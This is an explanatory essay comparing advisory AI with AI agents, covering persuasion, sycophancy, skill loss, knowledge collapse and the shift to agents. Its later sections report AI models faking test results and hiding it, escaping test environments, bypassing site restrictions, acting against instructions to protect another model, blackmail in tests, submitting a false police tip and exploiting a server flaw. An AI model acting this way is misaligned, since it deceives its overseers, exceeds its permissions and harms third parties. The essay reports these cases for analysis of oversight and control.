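Developers can at least avoid training advisers to persuade. In the 2025 experiments, the researchers trained a separate model to predict how much each possible reply would change the listener's opinion. At every turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This raised the persuasive effect of a small open model from about 6 points to 9, matching a far larger version of GPT-4o. Across the open models, it also lowered the share of accurate claims by about 2 points.

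A reward can favour persuasion without anybody intending it. Carroll and colleagues observe that developers often train language models on people's judgements of finished answers, which may teach a model to win approval by hiding information or by telling users what they want to hear (sycophancy). Shortening the period over which a system collects rewards isn't a reliable fix. It gives the system less time to gain reward by changing someone, but it also leaves later harms out of the reward. A recommender that optimises only for the next click will choose clickbait, while one that optimises over a longer period will account for users losing trust in it.

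LawZero's rule of consequence invariance would remove the incentive more thoroughly. Ordinary developers don't publish their methods, so it is hard to know how far they are from following this rule. Two versions of GPT-4o of about the same size, released seven months apart, differed by 3.5 points in persuasiveness. The newer version was more persuasive, but the share of its claims that were accurate was about 12.5 percentage points lower. Outsiders can't tell what in its later training made the difference.

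Training also matters less when the operator wants persuasion. Most of the models in these experiments had no special training in persuasion and were persuasive because the researchers told them to be. Instructions can also make a model less persuasive, as the accuracy instruction did for conspiracy theories, and GPT-5.2, a more recent model, almost always refused to argue for them. But an operator can leave out such an instruction, and anyone can remove the refusals from an open model. The method of drafting 12 replies doesn't need a persuasive chatbot, because the reply is chosen outside the chatbot. Someone could ask an honest predictor, trained exactly as LawZero proposes, which of the 12 would persuade a reader most, and send that one.

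## Dependence on AI advice

An AI adviser can persuade people on individual decisions, but daily use can also change what they are able to do without it, even if it never tries to sway them. The fourth premise of the case for advisory AI is that people keep the ability to judge and use the advice they get. Testing this premise requires evidence about people's habits as well as single conversations.

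### When it is reasonable to rely on an expert

Nobody can check everything they believe. In *Epistemic Dependence* (1985), the philosopher John Hardwig lists some things he believes without having the evidence, including that smoking causes lung cancer and that his car keeps stalling because the carburettor needs rebuilding. He could look into any one of these beliefs, but not all of them. Instead, he has good reason to think that someone else has good reasons for believing them.

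Hardwig concludes that it is sometimes irrational to think for oneself. A patient who reads a little about her symptoms and diagnoses herself will usually judge worse than even a mediocre doctor would. Experts rely on each other in the same way. Hardwig's example is a physics paper with 99 authors. None of them could have carried out the whole experiment alone, and many wouldn't know how the team had arrived at a particular number in the paper.

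A patient has few defences against bad medical advice. She can spot an obvious quack, but to confirm a subtler suspicion she would have to know what doctors know. She can ask other doctors about hers, but then she is relying on more experts. She can also question her doctor's motives, since he may have an interest in the outcome or be hiding a mistake. Hardwig thinks such suspicions matter more to laypeople than to colleagues, who can test a biased expert's arguments directly.

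Reliance on an adviser becomes dependence when it leaves a person unable to tell when the advice is wrong or to manage without it.

For Hardwig's patient and her cardiologist, the answer to both is no, yet her reliance seems reasonable because other people make up for what she can't do. Other cardiologists may notice her cardiologist's mistakes, and one of them can take over when he retires. An AI adviser could be just as safe to rely on, as long as enough people can still check it and do its work. That protection weakens if those people start relying on the AI too.

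### Pupils who practised with an assistant

People learn skills by practising, and an adviser can end up doing the practice for them. In *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues studied the effects of this in a large Turkish high school in autumn 2023. Nearly 1,000 pupils took part in four maths sessions. In each, a teacher reviewed a topic, the pupils worked on practice problems, and then they took an exam on very similar problems without notes or laptops.

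The researchers assigned each class to one of three ways of practising. Some classes had only their textbooks and notes. Others also had GPT Base, a chat program built on GPT-4 that worked much like ChatGPT. The rest had GPT Tutor, which used the same model but whose instructions included the teachers' solutions, a list of common mistakes, and an order to give hints and not answers.

| Practised with | Estimated practice score | Estimated exam score |
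| --- | --- | --- |
| Textbook and notes | 28.4% | 32.1% |
| GPT Base | 42.1% | 26.7% |
| GPT Tutor | 64.5% | 31.7% |

Pupils with GPT Base did much better in practice but scored 17% lower in the exam than pupils who had never had it. GPT Tutor more than doubled practice scores but made no detectable difference to exam scores.

GPT Base was right only 51% of the time when the researchers asked it for the answer to each practice problem ten times. But its mistakes don't seem to explain most of the loss, because pupils did worse in the exam even on the kinds of problem it had usually solved correctly. Bastani and colleagues think pupils used it as a crutch, asking for answers instead of working them out. Pupils with GPT Base didn't think they had learned less, and those with GPT Tutor wrongly thought they had done better in the exam.

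### Programmers learning a new tool

Something similar happened to adults learning on the job. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 programmers up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a Python library none of them had used. Half had a GPT-4o assistant that could write the whole solution if asked. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI. Those who had used the assistant averaged 50% and the others 67%, according to Techzine's *AI coding tools hinder skill development, research shows*.

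The assistant didn't make people significantly faster on average, partly because some spent up to 11 minutes composing questions. But everyone who had it completed both tasks, while four of the 26 people without it ran out of time.

The gap in quiz scores was widest on debugging, which means finding and explaining errors in code. This is a concern because debugging is how programmers notice that AI-written code is wrong. The programmers without the assistant ran into more errors and had to fix them alone, which is probably how they learned.

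Shen and Tamkin also watched the screen recordings and sorted most of the assistant's users into six groups.

| How they used the assistant | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked a little at first, then handed over the writing | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Had it repeatedly check and fix their code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
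| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Had it write the code, then asked questions until they understood it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

The programmers in the last row worked almost exactly like those in the first, apart from their follow-up questions. The groups are tiny, though, and people chose their own way of working, so the more curious programmers may have ended up in the better rows. The quiz came straight after the tasks, so it doesn't show what anyone would remember a month later.

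The researchers struggled to get people to work without AI. In one pilot study, 35% of participants in the group meant to work without AI used it anyway. In the next, which had stricter warnings, about 25% still did.

### Doctors who already had the skill

The pupils and programmers failed to gain a skill. Researchers have mostly pointed to colonoscopy for evidence that experts can lose one. In a colonoscopy, a doctor looks for adenomas, which are growths that can turn into cancer. The usual measure of how well a doctor searches is the share of examinations in which they find at least one adenoma.

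Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced a system for marking suspected growths on the screen and used it only on some days. The 19 doctors had an average of nearly 28 years' experience. In examinations without AI, their detection rate fell from 28.4% in the three months before the system arrived to 22.4% in the three months after.

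The study compared the two periods without randomising patients, and the patients differed. Those in the later period were slightly younger, which would lower the rate, and more of them were men, which would raise it. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for such differences. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, a commentary for American gastroenterologists, notes that the study didn't report how long the doctors spent looking, which can strongly affect how much they find. The average number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, found per examination hardly changed. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of doctors losing skill this way only in the Polish study.

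A Norwegian trial has since found no lasting loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had an AI system, while they used it, and after the researchers removed it. They measured the share of examinations that found a growth of at least 5 millimetres.

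| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The less experienced doctors found more while they had the system. After adjusting for differences between patients, Pedersen and colleagues found that neither group was significantly better or worse at the end than at the start.

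When researchers measured their unaided work, the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, but the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may be temporary. They also cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less across the screen while AI was running, a habit that could plausibly wear off. However, the experienced Norwegian doctors found no more with AI than without it, so they may never have relied on it much. Three of the less experienced Norwegian doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase.

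All these studies are small. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) points out that trials lack scale, while data on how people use AI don't show what they learn. Nobody has yet shown that skills are declining across a whole population.

### Accepting answers without checking them

A person can also have a skill and not use it. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer as one's own with hardly any scrutiny. They distinguish it from offloading, in which someone deliberately hands over a limited task, such as doing arithmetic with a calculator.

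The three experiments, with 1,372 people, used questions adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, whose questions have tempting wrong answers. In a well-known one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Asked for the price of the ball, many people think of 10 cents, but the answer is 5 cents.

In a set of experiments, some participants answered questions alone, while others had a chatbot they could consult or ignore. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give correct answers to some questions and wrong answers to others. People who had the chatbot consulted it on more than half of the questions. In the first experiment, their accuracy was 25 percentage points higher than that of people working alone when the chatbot was right, and 15 points lower when it was wrong. Using it also made people more confident, even after mistakes. The Next Web's *Wharton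 researchers coined ‘cognitive surrender’* reports that people accepted the wrong answers 80% of the time.

Paying people for each correct answer and giving them immediate feedback improved their scores, but they still did worse when the chatbot was wrong. People who trusted AI more, enjoyed effortful thinking less or scored lower on a test of reasoning ability were more likely to surrender.

The Turkish pupils seem to have behaved similarly. Bastani and colleagues' estimates imply that on a practice problem where GPT Base always reasoned wrongly, pupils who had access to it would have scored about 9 points out of 100 lower than those who had only a textbook.

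Even so, surrendering may be a sensible policy. If people gain 25 points when the chatbot is right and lose 15 when it is wrong, they come out ahead on average as long as it is right more than 15 / (15 + 25) = 37.5% of the time. With a chatbot that was right 95% of the time, and people who behaved as they did in the experiment, the average gain would be

0.95 × 25 − 0.05 × 15 = 23 points.

Hardwig would probably call these people rational. But in the remaining 5% of cases they would do worse than if they had worked alone, and they would be more confident. A better adviser makes such cases rarer, but it also gives people less reason to check its advice and less practice at checking. People may therefore be least likely to catch the mistakes of a very good adviser.

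### Advisers that agree with their users

Hardwig's patient could at least ask whether her doctor had a reason to mislead her. An AI has no career to protect, but training it on people's approval can make it tell them what they want to hear.

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 leading models with human respondents on questions about personal behaviour. The models endorsed the user's actions about 50% more often than people did, including when the user described deceiving someone or breaking the law.

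The researchers then ran experiments in which people brought a quarrel, either invented or from their own lives, to a flattering or a less flattering chatbot. Those who used the flattering one became more convinced that they were right and less willing to apologise or repair the relationship. They also thought its answers were better, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. The experiments measured what people said they would do after a brief exchange, so some of them may have apologised anyway.

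Two flatmates who argue over the washing-up might each ask their own chatbot who is right, and each be told that the other is being unreasonable. Both wanted a peaceful home, but they now know less about how to get one. Neither is likely to notice, because an adviser who agrees with you seems to have good judgement.

Sycophancy is harder to fix than wrong diagnoses because a company that made its chatbot less flattering might lose customers, while one that dropped a chatbot for giving bad medical advice would please them. LawZero's consequence invariance would rule out training a system on users' approval of its answers, but it wouldn't stop customers from choosing a more flattering competitor.

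### What people do with a real chatbot

The Claude study by Sharma, McCain and colleagues shows how common such problems are in ordinary use. To protect users' privacy, the researchers had language models rate the 1.5 million conversations so that nobody had to read them. The models rated how far each conversation could distort the user's beliefs, value judgements or actions, on a scale from none to severe.

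About one conversation in 1,300 had severe potential to distort the user's beliefs, for example when a chatbot enthusiastically confirmed a user's theory that people were persecuting them. The rate was about one in 2,100 for value judgements and about one in 6,000 for actions. Milder forms were much more common, at roughly one conversation in 50 to 70. The rates were highest in conversations about personal matters such as relationships. They also rose between late 2024 and late 2025, though the researchers couldn't tell why.

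These fractions are small, but on a service with 100 million conversations a day, one in 1,300 would be about 77,000 a day.

Users gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion. Ratings fell below average where there were signs that users had gone on to act against their own values or adopt judgements that weren't really theirs. But ratings stayed high where users seemed to have adopted false beliefs and acted on them, as one would expect if they hadn't found out that the beliefs were false. Only a minority of users rate their conversations, so the pattern may not hold for everyone. It still suggests that approval is a poor guide to whether advice has left someone better able to run their own life.

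### How a society could stop learning

If many people depend on the same advisers, there may be no one left who can check the advice or manage without it. In *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (2026), the economists Daron Acemoglu, Dingwen Kong and Asuman Ozdaglar model one way this could happen.

In the model, a good decision requires both general and specific knowledge. General knowledge, such as how a crop disease spreads, belongs to the whole community. Specific knowledge, such as what is wrong with a particular field, concerns one person's situation. The two are complements, meaning that each is worth more when there is more of the other.

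When people make an effort to learn something for themselves, they also add to what others know. A farmer who investigates her sick plants learns about her own field and adds a little to what everyone knows about the disease. She makes the effort for her own sake, so she ignores the benefit to others.

Then an AI offers accurate advice about each field. The farmer no longer needs to investigate, and her decisions improve. But she and her neighbours also stop adding to general knowledge. As that knowledge shrinks, investigating becomes less rewarding for those who still do it, so more of them stop. If the AI is accurate enough and people readily cut back their effort, general knowledge eventually disappears. Everyone still gets good advice about their own field, but without general knowledge they can't make full use of it.

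A made-up example shows why the feedback matters. Suppose 100 farmers all investigate, the stock of general knowledge is 100, and a fifth of it goes out of date each year. Each farmer who investigates adds 0.2 a year, so the stock stays at 100. If an AI persuaded half the farmers to stop and the other half continued, the stock would fall and settle at 50. Now suppose the number who investigate is always half the size of the stock. In the first year, 50 farmers investigate and the stock drops to 90. The next year 45 investigate and it drops to 81, and it keeps falling by 10% a year towards zero.

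In Acemoglu and colleagues' model, greater AI accuracy helps people up to a point and then harms them, so a planner might deliberately make the AI's advice less precise. A more attractive remedy is to improve the pooling of what people learn, which always helps in the model. The paper calls the AI "agentic", but it only makes recommendations, so the argument also applies to AI advisers.

The model's main weakness as a forecast is its assumption that only human effort adds to general knowledge. AI systems already make discoveries, and an AI adviser that talked to every farmer in a region might learn more about the disease than the farmers ever had. The knowledge would then survive, though perhaps no person would have it. The community would keep making good decisions but would have trouble noticing if the AI was wrong. Collapse seems most likely in fields where the AI depends on what people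 write down and they stop doing so.

### Losing influence gradually

Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe a broader danger in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They argue that economies, states and cultures have served people partly because they needed people. Firms need workers and customers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and cultures need people to make and pass on songs and stories. These needs give ordinary people influence even where they have no vote.

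As AI takes over these roles, institutions have less reason to pay attention to what people want. This can happen without any AI seizing power or even wanting it, as long as each firm or ministry chooses the cheaper or better option. The effects reinforce each other, since companies that no longer need workers can use their wealth to lobby for laws that suit them, and a government funded by taxes from such companies has less reason to resist.

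Much of this argument concerns AI that does the work, so it applies less strongly to AI that only gives advice. A nurse who follows an AI's advice still draws a wage, pays tax and can go on strike. But if the job no longer requires her judgement, more people could do it, and her employer may pay her less. An official who signs whatever the system recommends can still refuse, but he may no longer know enough to judge when he should. Kulveit and colleagues describe incentives but do not estimate how quickly any of this would happen.

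### Advisers that make people do the thinking

Dependence may come less from AI advice itself than from advisers that hand over finished answers. GPT Tutor differed from GPT Base only in its instructions, yet it avoided the drop in exam results that GPT Base caused. It didn't improve those results either, so at best it made practice easier without doing harm.

Other trials have found modest gains. *Making AI Tutoring Productive* (Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which more than 6,000 middle-school pupils practised maths on a computer with or without an AI tutor. The most encouraging results on a later test came when the tutor was used in a programme that required pupils to master each exercise, and even those gains were only marginally significant. Stanford SCALE's *Two Emerging Strategies for Using AI in Tutoring* describes a trial in which human tutors supervised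 a model that taught by asking questions. Pupils who worked with it later solved 66% of problems on new, harder topics, compared with 61% for pupils with human tutors alone and 56% for those who got only written hints.

In these trials a school or a researcher chose the design. Adults choosing for themselves may prefer the version that just gives them the answer, as some of Shen and Tamkin's programmers did. Those programmers were told to finish as fast as they could, but so are many people at work. A chatbot that asked users to guess before it answered would probably annoy most of them, and reasonably so if they had asked about a boiler.

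### Tools that replaced skills harmlessly

People have long given up skills to tools, usually without regret. Shen and Tamkin mention accounting software, which let professionals stop doing sums and concentrate on bookkeeping and tax strategy.

Calculators and satnavs have some advantages over an AI adviser. They do one narrow job, they are nearly always right, and their bad mistakes are often obvious, as when a satnav directs a driver into a lake. But GPT Base was wrong about half the time on problems that looked much like the ones it solved. Current models rarely make mistakes on school maths, so this gap in accuracy is shrinking. However, a calculator's user still has to decide which sum to do and what the result means. A chatbot can make those decisions too, so it can replace the judgement that people would use to check it.

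Autopilot is a less reassuring precedent. Bastani and colleagues note that America's aviation regulator recommended that pilots minimise their use of it so that they could still fly when it fails. Doctors and programmers could also practise regularly without AI, but that may not be enough. The Polish endoscopists did nearly half of their examinations without AI after it was introduced, and they still seem to have got worse. Practice may also need to include feedback on what people missed.

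### People who had no adviser before

Dependence on AI advice seems less risky for people who have never had access to a doctor, a lawyer or a tutor. They have no skill at judging professional advice to lose, and if the AI disappeared they would mostly be back where they started. Hardwig's point about the mediocre expert also supports their relying on AI, since mediocre advice is usually better than a guess. GiveDirectly's chatbot users in rural Rwanda are probably in this position for many of the questions they ask.

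People who lost access to an advice chatbot would be worse off than before they had it if it had replaced another source of help. A village health worker might leave if her patients stopped coming, and she wouldn't necessarily return if the chatbot service closed or began charging. The Kenyan trial also gives reason for caution, because the owners of weaker firms, who most needed advice, earned less with the AI assistant than without it.

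These users are also the least likely to have anyone who can check the advice. Hardwig's patient could ask a second doctor, but someone with no doctor can't. They could ask a chatbot from another company, which would help as long as the two didn't make the same mistakes, but models trained on much of the same text probably share some.

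## Whether an advisory AI stays advisory, and how it compares with an agent

The fifth premise of the case for advisory AI is that a system can stay advisory and still be useful enough. Someone who trusts an adviser completely, though, has little reason to keep carrying out its advice by hand. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Gwern Branwen argues that systems won't stay advisory, because agents will earn more, since people are slow to act on advice, and will become more intelligent, since they can choose what to observe, compute and learn.

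### The cost of waiting for a person

Gwern's economic argument uses Amdahl's law, a rule from computing about how much a job gains when one part of it speeds up. If a share p of the job becomes s times as fast, the whole job becomes

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

times as fast. Suppose getting a leaking roof repaired takes a homeowner ten hours: six to work out what is wrong and whom to hire, and four to make calls, fill in forms and pay. A perfect adviser that answered instantly would remove the six hours and make the job 2.5 times as fast. No adviser could improve on that, but an agent could take over the other four hours as well.

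Gwern's example is high-frequency trading, in which software buys and sells shares within fractions of a second. If a human overseer accounts for half the delay in each decision, improving the software can at most double the firm's speed. The better the software, the more the firm gains by removing the overseer, and it may remove them even if the unsupervised system is worse in other ways.

The overseer may also stop improving the decisions. In "advanced chess", where people play with the help of chess programs, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves themselves and used the program to catch blunders. Later the programs did most of the playing, and people picked among their suggestions. Gwern writes that by about 2007, games were increasingly decided by human mistakes, some as trivial as a misclick. Human players now mostly prepare openings for the program.

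The argument is weaker when a decision has to wait for something slower than a person. The farmers in Telangana got their forecast about 40 days before the rain, so a farmer who took an evening to think about it lost nothing. Approving a purchase takes a few seconds, a delay that would ruin a trading firm but hardly matters to someone buying a fridge. Gwern accepts that regulation and fear of rare disasters may slow the move to agents, but expects the pressure to adopt them to remain.

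### What a system gains by choosing

Gwern's argument about intelligence starts from a simple proof. An agent can do everything an adviser does, because it can choose to only answer. With enough experience to learn when acting doesn't help, it will do at least as well as the adviser, and better wherever choosing actions helps.

Suppose a chemist wants to know the lowest temperature at which a glue sets, which is somewhere between 0 and 100 degrees, and each test shows only whether the glue set. A system that chooses each test, always trying the temperature halfway between the highest failure and the lowest success, will narrow the answer to within 1 degree after seven tests, since 100/2⁷ is about 0.8. A system that learns from old records of tests at random temperatures will need about 200 tests for the same precision. To reach a hundredth of a degree, the first system needs 14 tests and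 the second about 20,000.

A system can also improve by choosing how long to work on a hard question, or which examples to train on. Gwern points to AlphaGo, a Google DeepMind program that learned to play Go like a professional from records of human games. It became superhuman only by playing against itself, which led it to positions that weren't in those records. Human records also leave out most of the stupid mistakes that experts avoid, so a system trained only on them may be safe in routine use but perform very badly outside it.

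Much of this applies to advisers too. Gwern counts almost any choice a program makes as an action, including which words of a question to focus on. Chatbots already make that choice without changing anything outside the conversation. AlphaGo also played against itself inside a computer, although a program that learns by trying to win acquires the kind of goal that LawZero wants to avoid.

An adviser's main loss is that it can't run tests in the outside world itself. It can still suggest a temperature, wait for the chemist to try it, and suggest the next one. Seven rounds of that are manageable for a glue, but the method would be impractical for teaching a robot arm to grip, another of Gwern's examples, because random movements almost never succeed and the system has to try, fail and adjust a great many times. Outside experiments therefore mainly take an adviser longer, so this part of the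 intelligence argument becomes the economic one again.

### How much of the intelligence comes from prediction

The computer scientist Boaz Barak replied to Gwern that agents and advisers would specialise. He argued that large predictors supply most of the intelligence, and a light layer on top turns them into a chatbot or a trading program. Developers first train a language model to predict the next word in a huge, fixed body of text, then adjust it with much less further training. For GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, he put prediction's share of the computing at 99.9%. A model can't take trillions of learning steps if it has to act and wait for a reward after each one. Barak doesn't deny that people will build agents or that agents are useful, and he doesn't insist on keeping humans in the loop.

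That layer has since become more important. Developers now use reinforcement learning heavily, rewarding a model for successful attempts at a task. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found faster progress on three measures, mostly in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and reinforcement learning is easy to apply. *METR Time Horizons*, a 2026 post about a widely used measure of agents' abilities, predicted that progress would slow once reinforcement learning used a sizeable share of computing. If that is right, a fairly small share of computing has been producing a large part of the gains.

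Barak's reply also gives little support to the fifth premise, even if he is right. If it takes a thousandth of the computing to turn a predictor into an agent, anyone who has a good adviser can have a good agent with little extra computing. Barak doesn't claim that advisers alone would bring the same economic benefits as agents. His view gives more support to the second premise, that a system can understand without wanting.

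### Whether hard tasks produce drive

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think that agents would emerge even if nobody set out to build them. In *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that developers grow AI systems through training and can't just decide that the result will be a docile tool. As training makes a system more effective, it tends to make it more driven, and longer tasks demand more initiative. They cite OpenAI's o1 model, which broke out of its test environment to fix a broken test, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which sometimes returned the values a test expected without solving the problem, and which users caught hiding this.

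Anthropic's October 2026 report on its models' behaviour on real websites lends this some support. The company described most of what it found as persistence, in which Claude worked around a restriction when it couldn't otherwise finish a task. According to The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards*, Anthropic is now removing or fixing training environments that rewarded such workarounds. So training did push models towards this behaviour, but developers can change what they reward. In tests that Anthropic described in 2026, agents sometimes acted against a user's instructions, for example to protect another model. The company has also reported substantial progress on its earlier tests, in which models had resorted to blackmail.

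This matters for advisers because companies mostly use the same models for chatbots and for agents. If a model has learned to finish tasks by any available route, taking away its tools limits it to giving advice but doesn't undo that training, so it might still choose its words to get a task finished. A predictor that had never trained on tasks, like LawZero's, would avoid this problem, so Yudkowsky and Soares's argument applies mainly to advisers made by taking away an agent's tools.

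### The move to agents in 2026

Companies are already building agents on purpose, so drive doesn't have to emerge by accident. Meta released a personal agent called Muse in the United States and Canada in early September 2026, and more than 10 million people had started using it by late October. Engadget's *Mark Zuckerberg says Meta is 'entering a new phase' with Muse* reports that people use it mostly for shopping and spend an average of $200 per purchase. Meta plans to charge businesses a fee on these transactions. Zuckerberg expects Muse to bring in more revenue per user than the company's existing apps, which earn several hundred dollars a year from each American user.

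Companies also have a reason to build agents that doesn't depend on Gwern's argument. A company that only gives advice can charge for it or sell advertisements beside it, but a company whose agent does the buying can take a cut of every sale. If the fee were 2%, for example, Meta would earn $4 on an average purchase and would need 75 purchases a year to make $300 from one user. Meta would then have a reason to prefer an agent that buys slightly too much, just as the adviser wants the council to overspend on flood defences.

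OpenAI introduced its own agents, called Dots, the same month. They run continuously and take on jobs before the user asks. In December it opened them to subscribers paying $20 a month. *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Forlini, 2026) presents this as a move in a contest between the two companies. Gwern predicted this kind of competition. But these products have added to AI advice without replacing it, and hundreds of millions of people still take personal questions to chatbots.

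Agents have also become much more capable. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of task that a model completes half the time, based on how long the task takes a skilled human. That length was about an hour in March 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that public models now reach up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers, and that the figure doubles about every 3.6 months, a tenfold increase in a year. If a person had to approve each of the hundreds of small steps in a 27-hour job, the approvals would soon take up most of the time.

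People still contribute more than AI models when answers are hard to check. METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Ordinary work is messier than METR's tasks too. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the company's agents completed 46% of internal research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The rate was 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues from such company data that benchmarks badly overstate how long a real task an agent can handle, and that the gap is growing. Even so, the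 agents' success rate doubled in seven months, which is fast.

The economic argument for agents therefore looks strongest for work with checkable results, such as software. People can also supervise an agent on such work by testing what it produces, without reading every step. An adviser keeps more of its value where the work depends on judgement, though METR finds that models are also improving on tasks that are hard to score.

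### An agent made from the Scientist AI

Bengio has moved towards agents. In an interview recorded in April 2026 with the podcast host Rob Wiblin, he conceded that people want agents and are building them. After its guardrail for other companies' systems, LawZero would build its own agent from the same predictor.

The agent would ask the predictor how likely each action is to achieve the user's goal and how likely it is to keep within a safety goal. Suppose a shopkeeper wants cheaper stock. Switching to an unknown supplier might have a 90% chance of cutting costs and a 4% chance of causing serious harm, while renegotiating with the old supplier might have a 70% chance of cutting costs and a 0.1% chance of causing serious harm. With a limit of 1% on serious harm, the agent would renegotiate. The predictor would still have no preference between the two options, since the goal comes from the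 shopkeeper and the limit from the designers.

Bengio believes that mathematics like that behind the predictor's safety bound can give such an agent similar guarantees, with some changes to training. The published theorem doesn't cover agents that developers build on top of the predictor. The more actions such an agent searches through, the more accurate the predictor has to be. Suppose the predictor wrongly judges one in 1,000 harmful actions safe. Someone who asks about a single harmful action has a 0.1% chance of hearing that it is safe. A program that tries 1,000 harmful actions, because they would reach the goal faster than the safe ones, has a 63% chance of finding at least one that the predictor judges safe, if the errors are independent.

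Others doubt that the Scientist AI will arrive in time. Even with government funding, LawZero has far less than the billions it would cost to build a model on the scale of those from the leading labs. Bengio answered that his method can reuse most of the techniques and data behind today's models and needn't cost more than they do. Wiblin asked why companies weren't investing in it if it would also make models more capable. Bengio said fierce competition keeps them focused on small changes to their current methods. He found it plausible that a company that had fallen behind might take a risk on something different.

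Speed may be a bigger problem than money. In January 2026, Bengio told Fortune that the work could take "a reasonable number of years" (Goldman, 2026, *AI 'godfather' Yoshua Bengio says he's found a fix*). At METR's rate, agents a year from now will handle tasks ten times as long. A guardrail has an easier job than the agent it checks because it only judges proposed actions, but whether one step is harmful can depend on the other 300 steps in the plan. When Wiblin raised the question of time, Bengio replied that even a 1% chance of everyone dying makes the attempt worthwhile. That is a good reason to fund the work, but not a reason to expect it to be finished before more capable agents arrive.

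### The same mistake from an agent and from an adviser

Anthropic's October report describes an agent going wrong. On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 was doing practice tasks on randomly chosen web pages when it came to a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder. It submitted a tip through the page's form, falsely claiming to remember seeing someone near a street named on the page. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* reports that the police system marked the tip as spam and nobody passed it on. Anthropic found the incident on 28 September.

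Suppose a council officer decides claims for housing support. An AI recommends "pay" or "refuse" for each claim, and she approves every recommendation without reading it.

| | Agent with internet access | Adviser with an officer who doesn't read |
| --- | --- | --- |
| How an error reaches the world | Directly, by any route the agent finds | Through her approval, by routes she already has |
| Who can stop it | The people who run it, or software that checks its actions | The officer, at every decision |
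| How fast it spreads | As fast as the software runs | As fast as she can click |
| How people detect it | By searching the agent's records | Mostly through complaints |
| Who answers for it | Probably the company that ran it | The officer, at least on paper |

The adviser's clearest advantage is that it can only do what the officer's screen allows. It can wrongly refuse a claim but can't send a tip to the police. An agent can find ways to act that nobody anticipated. Another Claude model ran into an error in a university's online analysis tool, found a flaw in a server script, and used it to run its own commands on the server.

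The adviser is also simple to stop in principle, because nothing happens unless the officer acts. An agent needs a safeguard that works as fast as it does. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes software that watches for attempts to escape a test environment, blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. If the officer never checks the advice, she is a worse safeguard than that software, but she could become a better one by starting to read it.

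An officer who spends six minutes on each claim can decide 80 in an eight-hour day. If she instead approves the AI's recommendations at five seconds a click, she can get through 5,760. If one recommendation in 100 is wrong, she would make nearly 58 wrong decisions a day. At six minutes a claim, she would see fewer than one wrong recommendation a day on average, and would probably catch it. An agent could go faster still, but an officer who approves claims this quickly has already lost most of the protection that working slowly gave.

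An agent's failures may be easier to detect than an advisory AI's. Anthropic took 72 days to find the false tip, a delay that the Philadelphia police called unacceptable. But the company had a full transcript, could search other transcripts for similar behaviour, and could test its new blocking tools against the cases it found. The council's files would attribute thousands of decisions to a qualified officer, and a refused claimant who suspected a mistake could not tell that no person had considered the claim.

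It is unsettled who is responsible for what an AI agent does. The police blamed Anthropic for the delay. In SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models' 'biased reasoning'*, the lawyer Ilia Kolochenko argues that once the victim of a hack by an AI agent files a criminal complaint, prosecutors must investigate and may have to bring charges. Responsibility seems clearer in the officer's case because her name is on the decision. But she would be answering for a judgement she never made, while the AI's maker could truthfully reply that it had only given advice.

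An adviser is therefore safer than an agent mostly because a person reads its advice, and Gwern's argument suggests that people will face economic pressure to skip that step.

### Advice by default, with narrow permission to act

A system between these two designs normally advises and can act only within limits its user has set. OpenAI's personal agents, called Dots, partly work this way. In an example from OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, a Dot notices that a television its user bought a few weeks ago is now $300 cheaper, checks the shop's price-matching policy, and starts a refund request once the user approves. The user must approve every purchase, and the payment system hides the card number from the agent. Engadget's *OpenAI brings its Dots personal agents* adds that a new screen will show what a Dot is doing and let users stop its tasks.

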